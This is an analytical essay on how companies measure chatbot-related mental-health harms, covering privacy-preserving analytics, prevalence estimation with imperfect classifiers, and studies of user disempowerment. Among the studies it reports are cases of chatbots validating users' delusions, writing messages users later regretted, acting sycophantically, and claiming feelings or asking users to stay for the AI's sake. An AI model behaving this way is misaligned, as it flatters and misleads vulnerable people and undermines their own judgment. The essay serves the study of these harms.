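Anthropic's safety runs of Clio omit the minimum group sizes and the final audit, so the few safety staff who can trace clusters back to accounts also see smaller groups. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, research runs never analyse a specific person's behaviour. The ten cases could therefore appear only in a safety run. But staff use safety runs mainly to find people who break the rules, and relying too heavily on a chatbot is not against the rules.

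The published Clio results exclude business customers, including companies that build their own products on Claude. A harm confined to a companion app made by one of those companies would not appear in them, however large its clusters were.

### Following one person over time

Clio's research runs analyse each transcript separately, and each study in the outside research programme drew its own random sample. Anthropic regards the separate samples as a protection, because combining studies does little to help an intruder identify anyone. It says it would reconsider if it supported research that followed users over time.

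Analyzing transcripts individually can show how common a warning sign is, but not whether it persists in the same people. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant once a month, and each month 100 of them write that they cannot decide anything without it. They could be a different 100 each time, most of whom soon feel better, or the same 100 all year. The monthly rate is 10% in both cases, but the second is much more worrying.

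OpenAI's method can tell these cases apart. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Automated classifiers labelled each conversation for features such as loneliness or possible dependence. Nobody read the conversations, and the study did not store their text. The researchers linked the labels and survey answers to the same internal user identifiers, so they could compare people's accounts of their own use with the labels on their conversations.

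If researchers keep only the labels, they cannot go back to the text to check whether an odd trend reflects a change in users or a classifier error. The labels are also sensitive. A record that an account showed signs of loneliness in January, February and March could reveal more about its owner than any one of the conversations.

### Stricter protection or more linkage

Mehta argues that people may avoid asking chatbots about mental health, domestic violence or immigration if they fear that their questions could appear in published analytics, even in aggregate. The experiment did not measure this effect, but it is plausible. It would also make the analysis less reliable, because the rate of warning signs would fall if people in distress stopped confiding in chatbots, even if they were no better off.

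Surveillance is another concern. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse a tool like Clio in ways that interfere with privacy or civil liberties. Anthropic's safeguards include access controls and limits on how long it keeps data, but these depend on company policy, and future management or a government could change them.

Results can also expose a community without identifying any of its members. For example, Anthropic counts it as a privacy harm if its data reveal something sensitive about the members of a recognisable local congregation. Differential privacy may not prevent this, because it limits the influence of any one record, and a pattern shared by a large group would remain if one member's conversation were removed.

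The case for linking more conversations is that some harms, such as a growing need for reassurance from a chatbot, show only in the sequence of one person's conversations. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) makes a related argument about misuse, explaining that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Anthropic's solution is to store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. This argument applies only partly to diffuse harm, because stopping a thief requires finding the account, while studying dependence requires only totals.

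A company can link conversations internally without publishing anything about individuals. For example, it could count the users whose share of conversations labelled as dependent had doubled in three months, and publish only that count. Each user would change the count by at most one. With ε = 0.1, the noise would be about 14 users, which is tolerable if the true count is in the hundreds. The ε values of successive releases add up, so publishing a new count every month for a year would bring the total to 1.2.

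The published figures would then reveal little about any one user, but the company would still hold the linked labels. The Google researchers acknowledge in *Urania* that differential privacy for published summaries does not address the risks of collecting the data in one place. With this protection, the main objection to linkage would concern who holds the records, for how long, and who else could obtain them.

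## Estimating how common a rare warning sign is

Once analysts have chosen a warning sign, they can run a classifier over the conversations and count how often the sign appears. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives such estimates for three possible signs of distress among ChatGPT users.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
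|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The numbers of people come from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, a column in a technology newsletter. They can't be added together, because some users show more than one sign. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares were still the same as in 2025, at least 700,000 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and at least 1.5 million would show each of the other two signs, but the shares may have changed.

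### What the share is a share of

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one message is enough to count a user for the week, while that user's other messages, such as questions about recipes and spreadsheets, still count toward the message total. For emotional attachment, the message share is a fifth of the user share. If the average user sent 50 messages a week, users who showed the sign would therefore send an average of about 10 messages that contained it. The user share is the better guide to how many people may need help, and the message share is the better guide to how often the model has to respond to messages containing the sign.

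The two figures for suicide measure slightly different things. The user share covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

A weekly share cannot be converted into a yearly one without knowing how often the sign recurs in the same people. If 0.15% of users show a sign each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show it every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different people show it each week. In a fixed group of 800 million users, that range is 1.2 million to 62 million people.

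The definition of the sign can change the result even more than the denominator does. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, had a language model classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The prevalence was 0.21% when they counted only conversations in which an identifiable real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as high, when they counted any conversation that touched on mental health. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found that published estimates of the share of AI users who use it for mental health range from 3% to 70%. Their own estimate is 27%, though they acknowledge that differences in data and definitions make any such figure doubtful.

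### False alarms when the sign is rare

Suppose that 0.1% of conversations really contain a warning sign, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million conversations, 1,000 contain the sign and the classifier catches 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000, which is 999 conversations. The second column of figures shows the results if specificity falls to 99.8%.

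| Per million conversations | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 999 | 1,998 |
| All flags | 1,899 (0.19%) | 2,898 (0.29%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 31% |

Even with the better classifier, the flagged share is nearly twice the true prevalence, and fewer than half of the flags are correct. The drop in specificity raises the flagged share by about 53%, although nothing has changed among the users. True prevalence would have to more than double, to 0.21%, to have the same effect. A drop of a tenth of a percentage point could easily go unnoticed, and might come from a new version of the classifier or from a television drama that prompts thousands of people to write fiction about suicide.

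OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the cases, and it compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It estimates that messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania at the same rate. At that prevalence, the better classifier in the example would make about 90 correct flags per million messages and 1,000 false ones, so only 8% of its flags would be correct. That classifier could not have produced OpenAI's figure of 0.01%, because its false alarms alone would come to 0.1% of messages. OpenAI must have used a more specific test, or checked or corrected the results. It did not publish its classifiers' sensitivity or specificity with the estimates, or say whether it had adjusted for error.

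False alarms also accumulate when analysts count users. Suppose one flagged message is enough to count a user, and the classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000. If its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 ordinary messages a week has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged that week, which is more than three times OpenAI's estimate for emotional attachment. For someone who sends 500, the chance is about 5%. Heavy users would then seem more troubled than light users even if nobody was.

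### Correcting a measured rate

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with imperfect medical tests. Let *p* be the share that the test flags, π the true prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged share consists of correct flags and false alarms:

p = Se · π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π).

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π̂ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

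For the better classifier in the example, this is (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000899 / 0.899 = 0.001, the true prevalence of 0.1%. If the test flags cases and non-cases equally often, the denominator is zero and the formula has no solution. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that such a test provides no information about prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for language models that grade text, because raw counts overstate rare features and understate common ones.

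The estimate can be unreliable because the formula's numerator subtracts one small number from another of similar size. In the example, it subtracts a false-alarm rate of 0.10% from a flagged share of 0.19%. An analyst who assumes a specificity of 99.95% gets a prevalence of 0.16%, while one who assumes 99.8% gets −0.01%, which is impossible. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about COVID-19 antibody surveys, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out that the estimator often gives negative results and that it treats the test's accuracy as known when researchers have only estimated it from data.

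The broad estimate from McBain and colleagues has this problem. Two people independently coded 370 conversations, and the classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95% against their agreed labels. At that specificity, it would flag 5% of conversations even if none concerned mental health, and it flagged 4.90%. The corrected prevalence is (0.049 − 0.05) / 0.82, or about −0.1%. This doesn't mean that nobody discussed mental health, because with so few conversations checked, the true specificity could plausibly be as high as 97.4%, which would give a prevalence of about 2.7%. The published confidence interval, 4.84% to 4.95%, includes only the uncertainty from sampling conversations, not the much larger uncertainty about the classifier.

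The error rates may be for a different measure from the one McBain and colleagues counted. Their published figures imply that the classifier flagged about 14% of the 370 conversations, nearly three times its 4.90% rate in the full collection. The label they checked was probably broader than the one used for the full collection. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the correction requires unbiased estimates of accuracy for the particular application.

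Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected estimate:

Var(π̂) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π̂)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π̂² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here *n* is the number of conversations that the classifier labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled non-cases and cases used to check it. When a sign is rare, π̂² is tiny, so errors in the estimated sensitivity hardly matter and most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. In the example, suppose the company classifies a million conversations and checks the classifier on 10,000 non-cases and 100 cases. The 95% interval for the prevalence then runs from 0.03% to 0.17%. The specificity term accounts for 97% of the variance, because 10,000 non-cases would produce only about 10 false alarms, and the count could easily be 5 or 16 by chance. Classifying another hundred million conversations would barely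 narrow the interval. To estimate the prevalence to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 475,000 non-cases.

Bayesian methods rule out negative prevalence estimates from the start and treat the error rates as uncertain. They are an improvement, but they can't supply information that the labelled conversations don't contain.

### Measuring the error rates

A random sample is a poor way to measure sensitivity when cases are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, people would have to read 10,000 conversations to find about 10 cases. If the classifier caught 9 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

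Researchers therefore use enriched samples, which contain more likely cases than ordinary traffic does. For example, in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), researchers labeled all 23,257 conversations about health or mental health, plus an equal number of randomly chosen others, for how much users disclosed and whether they sought support. Prevalence in such a sample is artificially high, so analysts must weight it back to the original mix before reporting it. Sensitivity and specificity need no such weighting, because analysts calculate sensitivity only from cases and specificity only from non-cases.

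This works only if the cases in the enriched sample resemble those in ordinary traffic. If researchers find suicidal conversations by searching for explicit phrases, they will overstate the classifier's sensitivity, because the test will miss people who hint at their intentions. A sample can also be harder than ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 27% of the August 2025 model's replies passed a new mental health test, against 93% for the October version. OpenAI built the test around cases in which its models were not yet giving ideal replies, and it warns that the failure rates do not represent average traffic.

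Another approach doesn't require knowing the specificity. Reviewers check a random sample of flagged conversations to estimate the share flagged correctly. In the example, 1,000 checks would put that share at 47%, give or take 3 points. Multiplying it by the 0.19% of conversations that were flagged gives 0.09%, and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives the true prevalence of 0.1%. Reviewers need to repeat the checks for each period because the share of correct flags changes with the prevalence. They also have to read private conversations about suicide or psychosis, which companies use automated analysis partly to avoid.

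Missed cases remain harder to estimate. The classifier in the example misses 100 cases among 998,101 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 of those to find one. A company that checks only flagged conversations cannot learn how many cases it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges that check AI agents handling customers' transactions, reports a judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults and flagged nothing on one set of conversations. Without human labels, a flagged rate of zero from such a judge does not show how high the true rate could be.

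### Disagreement among the experts

All these calculations assume that the human labels are correct. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 of its models' replies in serious mental health situations, and the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If each reply had a right answer, and the clinicians erred independently and equally often, each would be wrong about 13% to 18% of the time.

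Those ratings concern what ChatGPT should write, so they don't measure the error in the prevalence estimates. OpenAI did not report how often clinicians agreed that a user was showing signs of mania or unhealthy attachment. Recognising an explicit suicide plan may be easier than choosing the best reply to it. But clinicians normally diagnose mania by talking to the patient, and a few typed messages give them much less information.

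High agreement between reviewers can also be misleading when most conversations are obviously irrelevant. The two reviewers in the study by McBain and colleagues agreed on 94% of conversations, but they would have agreed on about 83% if each had assigned labels at random at the same rates. They disagreed about 22 conversations, in a sample that probably contained only about 40 true cases. A third reviewer settled the disagreements, but the labels for borderline cases remained uncertain.

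For a sign that appears in 0.1% of conversations, the human labels would have to be very reliable. If reviewers wrongly label one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as a case, they will find about as many false cases as real ones, and they cannot confirm that a classifier has a specificity of 99.9%. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure resolves their disagreements. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers epidemiological methods for diseases that no test identifies perfectly. These methods typically combine several imperfect tests, so their estimates depend on assumptions about whether the tests make the same mistakes.

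### Comparing one year's figure with the next

OpenAI presents its figures as initial estimates that may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. It says that because the conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers, and it warns that later measurements may not be directly comparable. If OpenAI reported next year that 0.10% of users showed signs of emotional attachment, down from 0.15%, fewer people could be attached, or OpenAI could have narrowed the definition. If it had kept the old classifier, running both the old and new ones on the same conversations would help distinguish between these explanations.

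A new chatbot can bias the comparison even if the classifier stays the same, because the classifier may make different errors on conversations with a different model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrated this with language models that graded two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. When Fiedler measured a grader's error rates on one model and used them for both, the corrected comparison could rank the less accurate model higher with high confidence. A company that measures its classifier's error rates on one version of a chatbot and reuses them for the next could similarly be wrong about whether a warning sign is becoming more common.

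Newer research has added detail on related questions but has not settled this one. McBain and colleagues still cited OpenAI's 2025 figure for psychosis and mania in August 2026. That month Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, released a privacy-protected dataset on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, intended to make simulated users more realistic. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI figures published in October showing that fewer than 2% of teenage users spend more than three hours at a stretch with the chatbot, but session length does not indicate whether a user is in distress.

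### The missing comparison with non-users

OpenAI notes that mental distress exists in every society, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are psychotic or suicidal. Whether 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania is a high number depends on how many there would be among 800 million similar people who do not use chatbots, a figure OpenAI's estimates do not include.

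National statistics are a poor substitute. Platformer cites a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US charity, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The gap between this and OpenAI's 0.15% doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually healthy, because the two figures measure different things. The American figure covers a year and one age group in one country, and it counts thoughts as well as plans. OpenAI's covers a week and depends on what people type, so it misses users in crisis who don't mention it to ChatGPT that week.

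People who don't use chatbots have no conversations to classify, so a fair comparison with chatbot users would need the same questionnaire or medical records for both groups, over the same period, adjusted for differences in age, country and earlier illness. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that wellbeing among about 2,000 Claude users tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. A study of users can show which kinds of use go with lower wellbeing, but it provides no baseline for people who have never used a chatbot.

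The rate of emotional attachment to ChatGPT is zero by definition among people who have never used it, so every case among users would count as an excess, even that of someone who would otherwise have become just as attached to an online forum. To find out whether attached users are worse off, researchers would have to compare something that exists in both users and non-users, such as loneliness or time spent with friends.

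## The difference between a warning sign and a harm

Some warning signs are much closer to harm than others. Suppose a user describes a quarrel and asks a chatbot whether their partner is manipulating them, and the chatbot says the partner definitely is. Giving a confident verdict after hearing one side is *model behaviour*, which anyone with the transcript can check. If the user trusts the verdict and is thinking of leaving, the exchange has *potential for harm*. *Actual harm* occurs if the verdict was wrong and the user ends a good relationship because of it. The transcript contains the behaviour and some evidence of the potential, but usually ends before any harm could occur.

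### Three hard cases

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between potential and actual harm with the example of a doctor. Doctors control access to prescription drugs and shape what patients understand about their illnesses, so a patient could accept a treatment they would have refused if they had known more. Whether that happens depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's best interest, as the patient sees it. Doctors study ethics partly because of this risk, but a patient who follows a doctor's advice is not necessarily harmed. Likewise, a user who tells a chatbot "you're the expert" may be about to follow sensible advice, such as having a mole examined.

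Affectionate role-play is harder to judge. If a user asks a chatbot to play a sweetheart, it may write that it misses them and is holding their hand. Taken literally, these are false claims to have feelings and a body, but a user who set up the game knows that. Another user may have started the same way and come to believe in the character. The chatbot's lines could be identical in both cases, so the text doesn't always show which one it is. In over half of one group of conversations that showed severe attachment to Claude, users called the relationship real rather than role-play.

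The third case is a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening and finds it comforting. The chatbot may be helping someone who would otherwise have sat alone and harming someone who would have phoned a friend, yet their conversations could be the same. "I have no one else to talk to" is a sign of distress, but the AI may have had no part in causing it.

### How the disempowerment study worked

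Sharma and colleagues studied how often conversations with Claude could weaken people's control over their own beliefs, values and actions. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking the economy above nature against their own values, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

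People's real values seldom appear in a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They defined three kinds of distortion potential, covering beliefs about reality, value judgments and actions. They also defined four *amplifying factors*, which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, reliance on it, and treatment of it as a superior authority.

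The analysis had three steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened 1,499,397 random consumer conversations from Claude.ai, dated 12 to 19 December 2025. It removed those with little relevance, such as pure coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. About 7% remained (110,233).
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each remaining conversation on seven four-level scales, from none to severe. Where it found moderate or severe distortion potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.
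3. Clio clustered the rated conversations by the behaviour in them, and the researchers read descriptions of the clusters.

The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Scale | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
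| Value judgment distortion potential | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user has no sense of self without Claude | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
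| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to Claude as a master | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

### What the ratings showed

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of the traffic.

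The clusters showed that in severe cases of reality distortion potential, users often described being followed or watched, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Claude more often endorsed what users already believed than invented false information. Most of these conversations escalated because users built new claims on each confirmation. In cases of action distortion potential, Claude typically wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, sometimes with instructions on when to send them. Users had asked for these scripts and rarely objected to anything in them.

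Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 conversation in 300. This scale describes the user's circumstances, whatever Claude did, so the figure shouldn't be reported as the rate at which Claude harms people. Any mention of suicidal thoughts counted as severe, even if Claude responded perfectly and the user went to get help. A lonely person could also receive a high rating without any evidence that the chatbot had made them lonelier.

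The ratings for distortion potential mostly rose with each amplifying factor, as the researchers had expected. However, Opus rated both from the same transcript. If a user's distress led Opus to rate Claude's replies higher for distortion potential, the two ratings would rise together even if the replies were no worse.

### Harm that seems to have happened

Sharma and colleagues call a distortion *actualized* when the conversation itself contains evidence that it happened. They found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and actualized action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). In some of these conversations, users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. In others, they had sent messages Claude drafted and then complained that the words weren't their own.

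These rates are probably lower bounds. If someone sends a message in the afternoon and regrets it at night, a classifier can detect the regret only if they return to the same conversation and say so. People who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false, and most of those in the study kept believing it. The instructions also required Opus to answer "unknown" whenever the evidence was unclear. Opus found no actualized distortion of value judgments, but a case counted only if the user adopted a value because of Claude and later disowned it in the same conversation.

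False alarms could still inflate the rates. Opus checked about 13,200 conversations for actualized action distortion, so wrongly flagging about 2% of them could produce all 270 cases. The researchers had tested these classifiers on only a handful of real examples because there were so few. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when they scanned the larger dataset. This argument is reassuring, but it is much weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

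The two rates also depend on different standards of proof. A user who said that Claude had convinced them of something false could count as actualized reality distortion, while actualized action distortion required both an action and regret about it. The higher rate for reality distortion therefore doesn't show that Claude distorts beliefs more often than actions. Opus checked moderate cases as well as severe ones, and about 10% of the two groups combined met the standard, so the 0.048% rate doesn't mean that most of the severe cases, at 0.076%, ended in distortion.

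Even an actualized case doesn't show what would have happened without Claude. A man who already believes his neighbours are spying on him may thank Claude for confirming it and move house. He might have moved anyway, or a friend might have talked him out of it.

### What agreement within one level means

To validate the scales, the researchers compared Opus's ratings with a person's. The two matched exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. The 350 pairs of ratings came from only 50 conversations, and one person supplied all the human ratings. All 50 conversations were in English, and users had rated each one with a thumbs up or down.

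On a scale with only four levels, agreement within one level is fairly easy to achieve. Two raters who chose levels at random, with equal probability, would agree within one level 62.5% of the time, because 10 of the 16 possible pairs are that close. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only when the human rating was "severe", so it would score 90% if a tenth of the human ratings were severe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly higher rate of exact matches with the human ratings (76%) than Opus, but the researchers chose Opus because it agreed within one level more often.

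The looser measure also counts a rating as correct when it confuses moderate with severe, although the study's best-known figure depends on that distinction. About 0.41% of conversations had moderate reality distortion potential. If Opus had wrongly rated a tenth of these as severe, they would account for 0.04 percentage points of the reported 0.076%, or more than half. If it had instead rated severe conversations as moderate, the true figure would be higher than reported. Haiku's screening adds another error. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it removed about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

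Reading the clusters exposed some mistakes that the agreement scores had not. Authority projection is the only scale on which severe cases outnumber moderate ones, and its clusters included many conversations that should have been rated "none" because users had made Claude call *them* master. Sharma and colleagues say that the study gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates, which seems right. The exact figures would be a poor baseline for noticing a rise of 10% or 20%.

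### The rise from 2024 to 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so to look back over a year the researchers used conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Opus rated 563,612 of these, from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. Actualized reality distortion reached about 1% of the sample in August and then declined somewhat.

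Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest rise. A new model that behaved worse would be an obvious explanation, but the rise took place over several months instead of in one step. Sharma and colleagues give several others, and they could not tell which were responsible:

- People may have discussed personal topics more often. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within the topics with the most distortion potential.
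- Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems as they got used to it.
- More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.
- Users may have had fewer technical failures to complain about, which would make the other conversations a larger share of the sample.

The last explanation could produce a rise without any change in Claude's manner or in its users' lives. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 rated conversations have distortion potential and 300 are complaints about broken code. If better models cut the complaints to 100, the sample shrinks to 800, and the same 40 conversations make up 5% of it instead of 4%. The share of ratings that were positive rose from 76% to 84% over the period, as one would expect if complaints had become rarer.

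Vulnerability rose more than any other amplifying factor. That scale describes users, not Claude's replies, so at least part of the change probably came from who was giving feedback or how much they revealed about themselves. The rise is a warning sign, but researchers can't investigate it much further with a sample that includes only users who chose to give feedback.

### Approval from the people at risk

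In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for all three kinds of distortion and consistent across topics. However, users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same question.

Approval ratings stayed above average in conversations with evidence that users had adopted false beliefs. They fell well below average for actualized action distortion, partly because a conversation counted only if the user expressed regret. A company that relied on ratings to detect harm would therefore notice users who regretted a message but miss those whom Claude had convinced of a conspiracy.

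Ratings like these can also affect later models, because developers train a *preference model* to predict which replies people prefer and then use its scores in training. Sharma and colleagues tested this effect with 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a standard preference model picked the ones it scored highest. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of disempowering picks. This suggests that ordinary preference training would neither make the problem much worse nor remove it.

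### Detecting behaviour without inferring harm

Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft check only the AI's replies, looking for eight behaviours. They don't judge whether a particular conversation was harmful or could lead to harm. In four of the behaviours, the AI claims to have consciousness, a human life history, a body or emotions. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the AI's sake, presents itself as a substitute for human company, promises to agree with the user whatever happens, or helps the user spy on someone. The definitions are narrow. For example, "I feel sad about that" counts as a claim to have emotions, but "I'm happy to help" does not.

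These behaviours are rare, so the researchers had a language model write prompts designed to provoke them and gave the prompts to several chatbots, collecting 47,062 synthetic replies. A language model judged each reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority vote became the label. One person independently labelled a selection of the replies, and 92% of those 2,959 labels matched the model's.

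The best detector was a cascade of two tests. A classifier that takes little compute first picks out possible cases from the embedding of each reply, with a threshold low enough to keep most of the true ones. A language model then judges only those cases, and the cascade flags a reply only if both tests are positive. On replies that a person had labelled, its average precision was 0.86, so 86% of its flags were correct. Its recall (sensitivity) was 0.76, so it missed about a quarter of the true cases. It needed 73% fewer language-model judgments than checking every reply for every behaviour. Its precision would be lower in ordinary traffic, where false alarms more easily outnumber true cases.

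The researchers then ran the cascade on real conversations. One set came from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examined chat logs from 19 people. The users or their families had shared them because they considered the experience psychologically harmful, so the evidence of harm came from outside the transcripts. The cascade flagged 14.9% of the 6,237 chatbot replies in this set, compared with 1.5% of 10,066 replies from WildChat, the public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

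A tenfold difference is encouraging, but the two sets differ in models and conversation topics as well as in harm. The WildChat figure is also puzzling, because a cascade that flags a reply only when the language model also does should not exceed the 0.4% that the model flagged when it classified every reply by itself. Either the model's outputs varied a lot between runs or one of the figures is wrong.

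In the 19 people's conversations, flagged behaviours tended to recur. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as replies in general to encourage it too. Akpinar and colleagues suggest monitoring runs of flagged replies, but their data can't show that runs predict harm, because everyone in the set had reported harm and there was no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much without being harmed. A long, harmless role-play in which the chatbot repeatedly claims to have feelings would also produce a run.

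Role-play also made real replies hard to classify. The language model alone flagged 26.7% of 7,637 replies from the companion app Replika for claiming a physical body. About three-quarters of these contained actions between asterisks, the usual way of writing stage directions in role-play. The cascade flagged fewer, perhaps because the researchers had left role-play out of its training examples. It is unclear which test was more accurate, because a user may treat a stage direction as part of a game or take it literally.

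### Choosing between the two approaches

The Microsoft approach lets developers correct a chatbot without first proving that it harmed anyone. If a new version promises unconditional agreement twice as often as the old one, they can train it to stop. The detectors also need less access to what users have written. But they would label an affectionate reply the same way whether it went to a novelist writing dialogue or to a lonely teenager, and Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not linked the behaviours to users' outcomes.

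Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring harm because they consider how users respond. They can distinguish a user who edits Claude's draft from one who sends every draft unchanged and asks what to do next. This requires more judgment at each step, including an important decision about which tasks should express a person's own values. Anthropic reports that researchers at Stanford, who counted work that affects others or is hard to undo, found people delegating consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations. But people set the direction themselves in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and moderate or severe action distortion potential appeared in less than 1%.

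The behaviour measure is therefore better for comparing versions of a model, and the measure of potential is better for deciding which users and topics to study more closely. Neither would help much with the invented assistant that offers to make the next small decision. Akpinar and colleagues exclude neutral offers of further help from their definition of encouraging attachment, and Opus had instructions to give low ratings when people delegated minor choices. Sharma and colleagues also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless the person needs the skill to perceive the world accurately or act on their values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Better classifiers won't resolve whether the ability to choose a dinner or a hotel unaided is more like navigation or judgment, because that is a question about values.

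Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance shows how measuring a model's behaviour can lead to a correction. Anthropic found that Claude was most often sycophantic in conversations about relationships, which was also the subject on which users pushed back most often. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of those in which they did not. Anthropic wrote training scenarios based on these patterns, then tested its next model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, although Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

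That result concerns what Claude writes, and the benefit to users remains unknown. About 22% of the people who asked for guidance mentioned also consulting friends, family, professionals or other sources. Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked otherwise, so it proposes interviewing users after they receive Claude's advice.

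## Testing whether chatbot use causes the harm

Interviewing users could show what they did after taking Claude's advice, but not what they would have done without it. Any claim about cause depends on that comparison. Chatbot use *causes* loneliness in someone if they would have been less lonely had they used the chatbot less. Use and loneliness are *correlated* if lonelier people tend to use chatbots more, whatever the reason.

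### Loneliness and heavy use

A company might find that heavy users of its chatbot are twice as likely to be lonely as light users. The chatbot could be making people lonelier, for example by filling evenings they would have spent with friends. But lonely people may turn to chatbots for company (reverse causation), or a third factor may affect both use and loneliness (confounding). For example, moving to a new city can leave someone with few friends nearby and many practical questions to ask a chatbot.

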